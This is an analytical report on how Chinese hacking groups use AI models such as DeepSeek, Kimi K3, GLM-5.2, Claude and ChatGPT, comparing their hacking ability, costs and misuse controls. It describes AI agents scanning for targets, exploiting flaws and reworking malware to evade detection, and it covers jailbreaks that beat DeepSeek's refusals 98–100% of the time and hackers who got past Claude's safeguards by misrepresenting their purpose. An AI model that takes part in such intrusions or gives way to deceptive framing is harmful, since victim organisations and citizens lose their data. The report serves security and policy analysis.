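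Other hackers have succeeded with Claude since 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha, at least two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations. They breached an education-technology company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Claude agents searched for targets and software flaws even while the operators were away, but the operators were more active in the break-ins. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not name an agency behind it.

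The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations. In most of the operations Anthropic described, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

Google's November case, with Russian-speaking hackers, had even less human involvement. Otto reported that the hackers' system compared widely used software before and after a fix, worked out what the flaw had been, and then wrote and ran an exploit. Data on the hackers' server suggested the targets were French websites. Such exploits often fail, however. Otto also reported that after the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work and had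 probably been written by AI.

Some reports of autonomous attacks describe only what the hackers intended. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Symantec captured the instructions for an agent meant to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec used a decoy that didn't run the agent's tools, so the capture doesn't show whether the agent would have worked.

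The evidence of autonomy is weaker for Chinese state-linked groups using DeepSeek. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in August, Hunt.io's researchers found Claude Code and DeepSeek's V4-Pro built into the workflow of a China-linked espionage campaign. The hackers' server held source code from victims, which suggests that some of the attacks succeeded. But the files don't show whether a person or a model stole them, or which of the two models helped. The telecoms case makes it plausible that such a group could leave most of an intrusion to DeepSeek, but the operator in that case had no known tie to the state.

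## Why do the hackers choose DeepSeek over stronger models?

TeamT5 called DeepSeek the hackers' favourite in August 2026, when anyone could already download two Chinese models that were probably better at hacking. TeamT5's researchers attributed the preference to DeepSeek's performance, low cost, weak safeguards and freedom to customise. DeepSeek is also easy to access from China, whereas Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies.

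Ordinary businesses choose Chinese models for similar reasons. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving the adoption of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy.

Most of these reasons explain why a hacker would pick DeepSeek over Claude, but not why one would pick it over Moonshot's Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June. Those are open-weight models too, and users can strip out GLM-5.2's safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the British and American governments tested it. Price, habit and timing are therefore the most likely reasons for preferring DeepSeek to its Chinese rivals.

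Customisation may matter less than TeamT5's researchers suggested. Bloomberg's article gives no example of a group that altered a model. The operator in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's hosted service, and the hacker who attacked South Korean banks probably got access through a reseller, so neither is likely to have changed the model's weights. State-linked groups have more reason to run their own copies, to keep their work secret.

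### Is DeepSeek good enough?

In mid-2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding flaws and analysing finished programs. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anthropic detected the hackers in its 2025 case in September, so they used an older Claude model than Opus 4.5. V4-Pro could therefore probably handle many of the small technical tasks that their framework gave to Claude.

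V4-Pro was weaker at long attacks. In a simulated break-in at a company, it did not get as far on average as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5.

A model at V4-Pro's level can do much of the preparatory work that makes up most of the known Chinese cases. DeepSeek's models have since improved. According to the technology blog Build Fast with AI, DeepSeek reported a score of 88.1 on the CyberGym test for V4.1-Flash. The agent that broke into the European telecoms company ran on a Flash model.

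### The government test of Kimi K3

AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 together. They published the results on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model.

Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the top American models were tested on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser and has to turn it into a working exploit. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the American models averaged 76.2%.

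K3's score of 32.2% includes credit for partial progress, so it is not a success rate. K3 never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run code of their choice. The best American models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 did better on the simulated company network that AISI had also used for V4-Pro. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

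The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company. The comparison with American models also overstates the practical difference for a hacker, because the testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public versions keep them on.

The joint test did not include DeepSeek, so neither the 32.2% nor the 76.2% figure directly measures its ability. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored below GLM-5.2 in AISI's separate tests, and GLM-5.2 scored below K3 in the joint test. V4-Pro would therefore probably have scored below K3 on ExploitBench, and perhaps below GLM-5.2's 24.4%. This supports TeamT5's remark that the hackers had access to stronger Chinese models. It also suggests that they weren't choosing DeepSeek for difficult work such as browser exploits.

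### What one long task costs

AI companies charge by the token. An agent sends its history back to the model at every step, so most of the tokens in a long task are ones the model has already processed. Companies charge much less for these "cached" tokens.

Suppose a task uses 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for each attempt on the simulated network. Assume that 98.5 million are cached input, 1 million are new input and 0.5 million are output. At DeepSeek's prices before its August increase, this task would have cost $1.23 on V4-Pro. AISI estimated $1.19 for a run of that length, so the assumed mix is realistic, at least for DeepSeek.

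The table applies the same mix to later prices. The rates for V4.1-Flash come from Build Fast with AI, those for K3 from Moonshot's price guide (Kimi, 2026), those for Claude from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and those for GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. The other two models' rates come from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), except the cached rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is an assumption based on OpenAI's usual 90% discount. The totals exclude fees for storing cached text and surcharges for very long requests.

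| Model | Cached input, per million tokens | New input, per million | Output, per million | One long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.20 | $2 | $10 | $26.70 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3 | $15 | $40.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $8 | $40 | $47.70 |
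| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.80 (assumed) | $8 | $40 | $106.80 |

K3 costs about 54 times as much as V4.1-Flash at off-peak rates. Before DeepSeek's August price increase, it cost about 33 times as much as V4-Pro. The real difference may be larger, because K3 tends to use many tokens. Solvimon cites measurements showing that comparable tasks cost 50–70% more on K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although the two had similar rates.

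AISI also compared V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 on short tasks that both could solve every time. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, costs less than DeepSeek does at peak times. Luna may be much worse at hacking, but cost probably isn't the main reason hackers avoid American models. Safeguards and blocked access are better explanations.

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours of 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays. Hackers who work office hours, as those in Anthropic's 2025 case did, would pay the higher peak rate.

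### Running the models privately

A group that wants to keep its requests secret has to run the model on hardware it controls. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, says K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes and that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 32 of the older H100s. Spheron (2026), another rental company, offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour in November.

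The DeepSeek rows below are estimates made by dividing the size of each model's weights by the 288 gigabytes of memory on a B300, and assuming that each chip rents for an eighth of Spheron's price.

| Model | Size of weights | B300 chips needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April) | 160 GB | 1 | About $7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August) | 893 GB | 4 | About $27 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 8 | About $54 |

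K3 also needs more computing than V4 Flash. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, eight times the 13 billion that Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists for V4 Flash. One server can run K3, but Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for heavy use, according to Northflank, which sells hosting.

Hosting the model privately rarely saves money at DeepSeek's prices. The hourly rent for four B300 GPUs would pay for about 36 long tasks on V4.1-Flash through DeepSeek's service. A group would need another reason to host the model itself, such as secrecy or the wish to retrain it.

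### Is Kimi K3 too expensive for hackers?

TeamT5's researchers told Bloomberg that they had not yet recorded an attack involving K3, which they believed was "prohibitively expensive for hackers to run". It is hard to believe that the price would deter a state agency. A group that ran one long K3 task against each of 500 organisations would pay Moonshot about $20,000. I-Soon charged at least about $10,000 for access to a single email inbox, enough for about 250 such tasks.

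The claim is more plausible for a small contractor that wants a private copy. Renting eight B300s around the clock costs about $39,000 a month, nearly as much as the ten-person start-up charged for its cheapest software. But the start-up could rent the chips only when it needed them, at about $430 for eight hours.

Contractors may still prefer DeepSeek even if they can afford K3. A firm that sells stolen data makes more profit when it spends less, and much of the work, such as collecting internet addresses, is too simple to justify paying $40 to have K3 do it. For the price of one long K3 task, a group can make more than 50 attempts with V4.1-Flash. The extra attempts help when success depends on finding a poorly protected target, but not when the attack includes a step that the cheaper model can't do.

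TeamT5 also had very little time to see K3 in use. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and its weights on July 27, and Bloomberg published its article four weeks after that. Investigators often take longer than that to find and describe an attack. Unit 42, for example, published its account of the Zhuhai session 12 weeks after the session. Even if some hackers had started using K3 on its first day, TeamT5 could easily have had no record of it by late August, so the lack of K3 cases is weak evidence about whether its price put hackers off.

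The delay matters less for GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16. CAISI (2026) judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46, far more than one on V4-Pro. Price better explains why the hackers chose DeepSeek over GLM-5.2, although Bloomberg did not report whether TeamT5 had looked for GLM-5.2.

### Habit

DeepSeek had been famous for a year and a half when K3 appeared. By then hackers had probably written scripts for its models and learned which tasks the models got wrong. Switching means retesting the scripts and learning the new model's weaknesses, which a busy group might put off while the old model works.

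Habit probably isn't a strong barrier to switching models, though. Artex works with many companies' models, and DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a lot of existing software can switch between these companies' models with little change. The hacker who attacked the South Korean banks used models from three developers.

Some hackers may have moved to a newer DeepSeek model without deciding to. When V4.1-Flash came out on September 10, DeepSeek (2026) said it would temporarily send requests for V4-Flash to the new model, and would do the same with requests for V4-Pro from September 14. An old script would have kept working and received better answers. This rerouting may partly explain why the FBI found in November that Flash models dominated on attackers' copies of Artex. Some of those attackers may have preferred Flash, but DeepSeek's own service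 had stopped offering Pro.

### What would change the preference?

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which replaced K3 as its main model in October, costs a third less than K3, but a long task still costs about 36 times as much as on V4.1-Flash. Small price cuts are unlikely to attract hackers who use AI for routine work. DeepSeek could also raise its prices a good deal before K3 became competitive. Even after DeepSeek's August increase, a long task on V4-Pro cost between $3.82 and $7.63 in early September, less than a fifth of K3's price.

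A clear advantage in ability would matter more, at least for difficult targets. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap keeps narrowing, hackers will soon be able to download a much better model than the DeepSeek ones TeamT5 saw.

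Developers can also make a new model less attractive to hackers. Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Hackers can still use the older K3, because Moonshot published its weights in July.

A group doesn't have to give up DeepSeek to use a stronger model. Out of 100 long tasks, it could do 99 on V4.1-Flash and the hardest one on K3 for about $114. Doing all 100 on K3 would cost about $4,000.

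## How weak are the misuse controls on DeepSeek and other open models?

DeepSeek has controls against misuse, so Pérez Izquierdo was wrong to call them practically nonexistent. Its models refuse openly malicious requests, and its terms ban hacking. The company can also read what people send to its hosted service and close their accounts. But outside testers got past the refusals almost every time, and DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published evidence that it catches hackers or shuts them out.

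Pérez Izquierdo also blamed the openness of Chinese models, writing that they either lack protections or are easy to modify. Openness doesn't explain the July case in the same article, because the operator in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could have applied all its safeguards.

### What DeepSeek's models refuse

DeepSeek has written little about how it teaches its models to refuse. For R1, it described a second stage of training to make the model more helpful and less harmful, which evaluated both the model's reasoning and its final answer. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment of R1 by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes that description. *DeepSeek-V4* has no section on safety. It compares V4-Pro with rival models on more than 20 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work, none of which measures whether the model refuses harmful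 requests.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They asked for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model blocked every direct request. They then used three jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. These worked 98–100% of the time in every subject area.

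The quickest of the three took about 15 minutes of work. Someone had posted it on social media for V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. This is probably the most damaging finding, because a filter can easily recognise fixed text that is already public, yet DeepSeek had apparently not blocked it even on its own service.

DeepSeek may have been slow to learn of the problem. Stanford CRFM found that DeepSeek had a security email address but no clear process for reporting flaws in the model and no reward for people who discover them. DeepSeek's terms also forbid unauthorised probing, with no exception for good-faith researchers.

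Struppek and colleagues judged the model's answers but didn't use them to attack anything. However, they found that the model kept nearly all its coding ability under the jailbreaks, so the answers were probably useful. Their test dates from May 2026, when V4 was still a preview, and DeepSeek may have improved its safeguards since.

The US government's best-known figure comes from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 press release from NIST, the American standards institute. CAISI, which is part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models. The most secure, R1-0528 from May 2025, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

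TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using their makers' services. CAISI almost certainly couldn't have done this with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, because their weights aren't public. It may therefore have compared DeepSeek models that had no outside filters with American models that did. The press release also had a political purpose, quoting the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But Struppek and colleagues found much the same weakness in a newer model on DeepSeek's own service, so the result doesn't depend on how CAISI ran its test.

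CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro covered only the model's ability and cost. The 94% figure applies to an earlier model that is now a year and a half old.

### Refusals depend on how a request looks

V4-Pro rarely refused when AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks. Its refusals mainly came on tasks that involved working out how a finished program operates, and they didn't hold up the tests.

V4-Pro blocked every direct request in one test and hardly any task in another, probably because Struppek and colleagues made obviously harmful requests, whereas AISI set technical exercises of the kind that security students practise on. AISI also ran the model outside DeepSeek's own service, so filters may account for part of the difference.

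Much of what hackers need looks harmless by itself. A model would probably refuse if the group attacking Lantern Pumps asked for help stealing pump designs, but a request for a list of the company's internet addresses would look the same as one from Lantern's own IT staff. Teleboyi used DeepSeek for this second kind of request.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the same difference in another Chinese model. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model never refused during 10 exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, which had no openly malicious purpose and allowed up to 300 turns each.

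The second test is closer to how state-linked groups have used AI, since they mostly want help with code. But security researchers also write exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that refused all such work would hinder them too. A low refusal rate on technical tasks therefore isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, though it does mean that refusals can't be the main defence against skilled hackers.

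### Do other open models refuse more?

GLM-5.2's results suggest that an open-weight model can have fairly robust refusals. CAISI thought it might be more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison, which included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a hacker who got past its refusals might still not have received a useful answer.

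CAISI's 2025 evaluation included four American models, one of which, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight like DeepSeek's. According to TechRepublic, the American models complied with 5–12% of harmful requests when tested with public jailbreaks, compared with 95–100% for DeepSeek's. If those figures include gpt-oss, it refused far more often than DeepSeek's models did, so their weak refusals are partly a result of how DeepSeek trains them and not just of publishing the weights.

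UK AISI and CAISI gave no figure for how Kimi K3 responds to openly malicious requests, and none of these refusal tests covered Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Tester | Where the model ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | NIST, 2025 | Downloaded weights | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | DeepSeek's own service | Blocked all direct requests; jailbreaks worked 98–100% of the time |
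| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, mid-2026 | Not DeepSeek's own service | Occasionally refused technical hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Downloaded weights | Refused most of 30 malicious requests and none of 10 exploit-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Hosted, before the weights were public | Attempted exploits and simulated attacks |

The testers asked the models for different things, so these results can't be used to rank the models. In its 2026 comparison, CAISI also left the American developers' outer filters on and added none to the Chinese models. This matches what a hacker would face when running a Chinese model privately, but it exaggerates the difference in the models' own training.

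### What DeepSeek can see on its own service

DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) give the company plenty of power to act against hackers. They ban illegal uses and content that gives instructions for a crime. They also forbid probing networks for weaknesses or entering other people's systems without permission, though that clause is mainly meant to protect DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek may review users' behaviour by "technical means", filter risky material and build databases to recognise illegal content. It can suspend or close an account and bar the user from registering again. It also says it will keep records of suspected crimes and report them to the authorities.

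Most of these clauses describe what DeepSeek may do, without committing it to check any particular traffic or specifying what would prompt a review.

A second document, DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2025), covers the API and puts much of the responsibility on customers. It calls the API a "neutral, basic model technology" service that can't determine how people use the products built on it. Developers must monitor for misuse and manage their own users' behaviour. This arrangement makes sense for a business whose chatbot has thousands of users, but the Zhuhai operator was both the developer and the only user, so the terms made the hacker responsible for monitoring their own misuse.

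DeepSeek's filters are also optional. When Stanford CRFM assessed R1, it found that DeepSeek offered developers no protections. DeepSeek has since added safety checks, but a hacker using a private script has no reason to switch them on. Struppek and colleagues don't say whether they had the checks on.

DeepSeek was in a good position to notice the Zhuhai operator. Because agents resend their history at each step, DeepSeek's computers probably received most of what Unit 42 later found in the agent's logs, including lists of other people's systems and the results of failed attacks. A person reading the session would quickly have understood what was happening. Software might have flagged it too, although legitimate security testing can look similar.

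The operator doesn't seem to have worried much about DeepSeek's misuse controls. Unit 42 found that the operator connected to DeepSeek directly but routed Claude Code and Codex through an intermediary to be harder to trace. That may mean the operator expected more scrutiny from American companies, but it's weak evidence because people in China often need an intermediary to use those companies' services at all.

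### Does DeepSeek close hackers' accounts?

Unit 42 reports that OpenAI's systems disabled an account that OpenAI believed was linked to the campaign, after repeated attempts to break its rules, but doesn't mention any action by DeepSeek against the operator. Refusing requests does little to stop a persistent hacker unless the provider also keeps track of the refusals and eventually closes the account.

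Stanford CRFM credited DeepSeek with describing the penalties that users face and noted that its privacy policy mentions safety monitoring. But it found no policy for reporting misuse and no statistics on how often DeepSeek imposes those penalties, so the company may have closed accounts without telling anyone. That assessment dates from the time of R1, and DeepSeek could have started publishing such information since.

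Without any figures, outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek quietly closes hackers' accounts or never looks for them. Anthropic, by comparison, has published an analysis of accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity. Even a short report from DeepSeek on the Zhuhai account would be informative, since Unit 42 has already made the case public.

Closing accounts also has limits. DeepSeek lets people register with an email address or an account from another service, so a banned hacker could easily return under a new name unless DeepSeek compared payments or internet connections. Resellers make hackers harder to ban. The hacker who attacked South Korean banks probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, in which case DeepSeek would have seen the reseller's account and perhaps many customers' requests mixed together. Closing that account would also cut off the reseller's innocent customers.

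Other companies that host open-weight models can also act against misuse. Databricks, an American data company, offers Moonshot's Kimi models and reserves the right to suspend customers immediately if it reasonably suspects them of breaking its terms. This helps only when a hacker uses a host that enforces such terms.

### Why DeepSeek can't take back its weights

When a group runs a downloaded model on its own computers, DeepSeek can't tell that anyone is using it. DeepSeek could delete the files from the sites where it published them, but people who already have copies could keep them and share them again. Releasing a better model doesn't replace private copies of V4 either, though DeepSeek can move users of its hosted service to V4.1. DeepSeek can also block a newly discovered jailbreak on its own service, but as Struppek and colleagues point out, every copy that people have already downloaded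 remains vulnerable.

CAISI measured only how easily people can misuse a model through prompts. It treats its results as a minimum because anyone who runs a downloaded model can also remove its trained refusals. AISI describes the risk from releasing highly cyber-capable open-weight models as "persistent and irreversible".

Licences add very little protection against misuse. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence with no prohibited uses, according to Stanford CRFM. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, describes another DeepSeek licence that prohibits certain activities, but it doesn't specify which models the licence covers. Even under a strict licence, DeepSeek could take legal action only after finding out who was running the model, which a victim of the attack would probably learn first.

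### What Chinese rules require

Chinese law bans hacking whether or not the hacker uses AI. The Cybersecurity Law forbids people to break into others' networks, supply programs made specifically for that purpose, or give technical support to someone they know is doing it. A general-purpose model isn't made specifically for hacking, so DeepSeek would probably break this law only if it kept serving a customer it knew was carrying out attacks.

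China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal use must take steps such as warning, restricting or cutting off the user, and must keep records and report to the authorities. DeepSeek's terms list almost the same steps. But the duty applies only after the provider discovers illegal use, so a company that rarely checks for it will rarely have to act. The measures also require security assessments of services that can influence public opinion, which suggests that regulators were more concerned about what chatbots say than about hacking. Because the measures regulate services, they barely affect someone who runs a downloaded model privately.

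Reporting hackers to the Chinese authorities won't stop the ones who work for those authorities. If DeepSeek reported a contractor that sells to the police, officials might do nothing.

The rules should work better against someone like the Zhuhai operator, who was apparently independent of the state. The operator's agent was also looking for vulnerable systems in China, which gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to care. If DeepSeek noticed the session, it had a legal duty and a strong incentive to act. The lack of any reported action suggests that DeepSeek wasn't looking closely, although it could have made a report to the police that never became public.

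DeepSeek has also joined a voluntary scheme, the China AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework. Stanford CRFM credited it for disclosing this but quotes no promise about hacking. In a statement that Stanford CRFM reproduces, DeepSeek argued that such pledges are a poor way to compare companies across countries, because China relies more on legislation and official oversight than the United States does. That's a fair point about pledges, but it would be more reassuring if DeepSeek or the regulators published how often the oversight leads to action against hackers.

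### The case for releasing the weights anyway

DeepSeek hasn't publicly answered TeamT5's criticism of its safeguards, but it found in its own evaluation that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to a news summary on Longterm Wiki. Its December policy on testing models without filters reflects the same concern.

DeepSeek describes its technology as neutral. This is a reasonable defence for downloaded weights, because the company can't see how people use them. The defence is weaker for the hosted service, where DeepSeek processes every request and charges for it.

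Open weights have considerable benefits. AISI, which warns about the risks, also points out that organisations can run these models without sending data to the developer and can adapt them to particular tasks. They pay only for computing, and the developer can't change or retire a model they depend on. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, also requires access to the weights.

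Defenders use these models too. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions reviewing code, deciding which flaws to fix first, and investigating breaches. A company like Lantern Pumps might want to search its own mail server for flaws with a private model, so that no outside provider learns about them. But attackers get the same privacy, and a developer can't publish the weights for defenders without also making them available to attackers.

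Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends partly on how quickly defenders act. Open models trail closed ones by months, and AISI regards this gap as time to prepare, since defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws first. That helps only organisations that install the fixes. The DeepSeek agent that broke into a European telecoms provider used two old flaws to help it spread through the network.

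DeepSeek could block well-known jailbreaks and close hackers' accounts on its hosted service without losing any of these benefits, because it could still publish its weights. Some groups would respond by running private copies, but that would cost most of them far more than they pay DeepSeek now.

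## Do the safeguards on American models stop the same hackers?

Safeguards have not kept Chinese hackers away from American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all caught Chinese groups using theirs, and Taiwanese researchers have described further cases. Charles Li of TeamT5 said that Western safeguards are much harder to get past than DeepSeek's, which can be true even if they fail a few times. To check his claim, we would need to know how much effort the hackers spent and how many of them gave up, but very little of that information is public.

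The public cases probably make American safeguards look worse than they are. Investigators may find traces of Claude in a victim's network when it helps with a break-in. But if Claude refuses and the hackers turn to DeepSeek, investigators find at most some evidence of DeepSeek, and only Anthropic has a record of the refusal.

### Slime22 and Claude Code

TeamT5 itself provided the clearest example of the safeguards failing. Slime22 had broken into a Taiwanese technology company. According to NDTV, the hackers set up a well-known package of security-testing tools and had Claude use it to try to reach more of the company's computers. They got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

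Slime22 had already breached the company before it used Claude. But helping hackers move through a victim's network is more serious than translating a message or tidying up a script. Such requests are also hard for a model to judge, because authorised security testing looks much the same.

The case shows that at least one group found the extra effort worthwhile. How much effort it took is unclear, because Bloomberg did not report whether Claude refused at first, how long the hackers needed, or whether Anthropic noticed and closed their account. Bloomberg also did not describe Slime22's tie to the Chinese state.

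The hackers in Anthropic's September 2025 case had also misled Claude about their purpose. Anthropic disclosed this nine months before Bloomberg's article, so the company knew about the general weakness. But Bloomberg gave no date for Slime22's attack, which may have happened before Anthropic had time to respond.

### The tool seller that consulted ChatGPT

CyCraft's discovery is a harder test for safeguards, because the request may have looked innocent. During an attack on a Western think tank, the hackers copied an employee's database of messages from the encrypted app Signal. They then asked ChatGPT to help build a software module to decrypt it, according to screenshots that Bloomberg reviewed. Bloomberg didn't report whether the module worked or whether ChatGPT refused any part of the job.

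People have lawful reasons to ask for this kind of help. A forensic investigator might need to read a suspect's messages, and someone with a broken phone might want to recover their own. OpenAI would have had to look at the rest of the account's activity to tell whether this user had a lawful reason.

The hackers worked for the small start-up that sold its hacking software to at least four groups, one of which overlapped with Mustang Panda. If the module worked and the start-up added it to its product, one exchange with ChatGPT could have helped all of these groups, even if none of them had an OpenAI account. Closing the start-up's account would not have removed the module from copies it had already sold.

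The most recent screenshots dated from February 2026. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had noticed the start-up before Bloomberg asked about it.

### Claude Code running on DeepSeek

Another case probably isn't a failure of Anthropic's safeguards, although it looks like one at first. In June 2026, Hunt.io found an open folder on a server in Hong Kong. It described the folder in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), published in July, although Cyber Security News dated the discovery to August.

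The folder held 2,431 files. The hackers had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and successfully attacked two Taiwanese companies, a chemical manufacturer and a maker of telecoms equipment. From the Thai system they took the names, national ID numbers and positions of government employees. In Afghanistan they obtained passwords to a database of citizens' complaints. They also scanned more than 5,890 government computers across 10 countries. They copied the web pages of two local governments in the United States, but Hunt.io found no break-in there.

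The notes were in Simplified Chinese, and Hunt.io considered the campaign consistent with hackers based in China but did not name a group. The hackers were attacking financial companies at the same time, so espionage may not have been their only aim.

Claude Code is an agent framework, not a model. It normally sends requests to Claude, but users can connect it to other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. Hunt.io wrote that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was the "underlying reasoning model", which planned the attacks and wrote the scripts. Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of the sessions.

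If DeepSeek answered all the requests, Claude received none to refuse, and Anthropic had no conversations to monitor. Hunt.io also used the confusing term "two-model split". It didn't publish which model answered each request, so Claude may have handled some. But its description fits a group that used Anthropic's software with DeepSeek's model.

The hackers may have chosen this arrangement because Claude would have refused to help. They may also have wanted to save money, or had no access to Claude.

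A report that mentions only Claude Code does not establish which model the hackers used with it. Slime22 probably used Claude, because TeamT5 said the hackers had to get past safeguards.

### Did Claude and Codex refuse the Zhuhai operator?

Pérez Izquierdo wrote that Claude and Codex refused offensive tasks when tested "under the same parameters" as DeepSeek. Unit 42 described no such test, though that result would be strong evidence for Li's claim.

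Unit 42 recovered ten entries from the operator's use of Claude Code, from three sessions. They were checks on which model was selected, connection tests and one request to install software. Claude can't have refused to help with an attack in those sessions, because the operator didn't ask it to.

Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so the only evidence of refusals comes from OpenAI. The company told Unit 42 that it had refused some requests and disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

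OpenAI did this before Unit 42 shared its findings, so its systems detected the account without a tip from these investigators. That is evidence in favour of the safeguards, although it comes from the company that runs them. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of refusals, the requests it refused, or the date it closed the account. It also didn't say how many of the operator's other requests it had answered, so Codex may have helped with the manual attacks.

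The claim about Codex is therefore partly right, and the claim about Claude has no support in the logs. Neither was used under the "same parameters" as DeepSeek, because the operator ran DeepSeek through the Hermes framework and used the American models through their own coding tools and an intermediary. A fair test would give each model the same tasks, framework and number of attempts. CAISI's 2025 evaluation came closer to this. In it, jailbreaks worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on American ones, which supports Li's argument much better than the Zhuhai case does.

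Unit 42 was more careful than Infobae. It wrote that the American companies' controls "likely" made their models less useful for autonomous attacks, and that this likely led the operator to DeepSeek. That is plausible, but the operator may have had other reasons. The operator already knew DeepSeek well, having used it in a news feed on software flaws to pick out the ones worth exploiting. The operator had also set up several other Chinese models but barely used them, and strict American safeguards can't explain why the operator preferred DeepSeek to those. Unit 42 found only two sessions with Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding tool.

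### What happens when a company closes an account

OpenAI has been closing the accounts of Chinese state-linked groups since at least mid-2025. Its *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes accounts that used infrastructure related to two such groups, also known as APT15 and APT5. The people using these accounts wanted help with research on software flaws, scripts, translation and technical problems.

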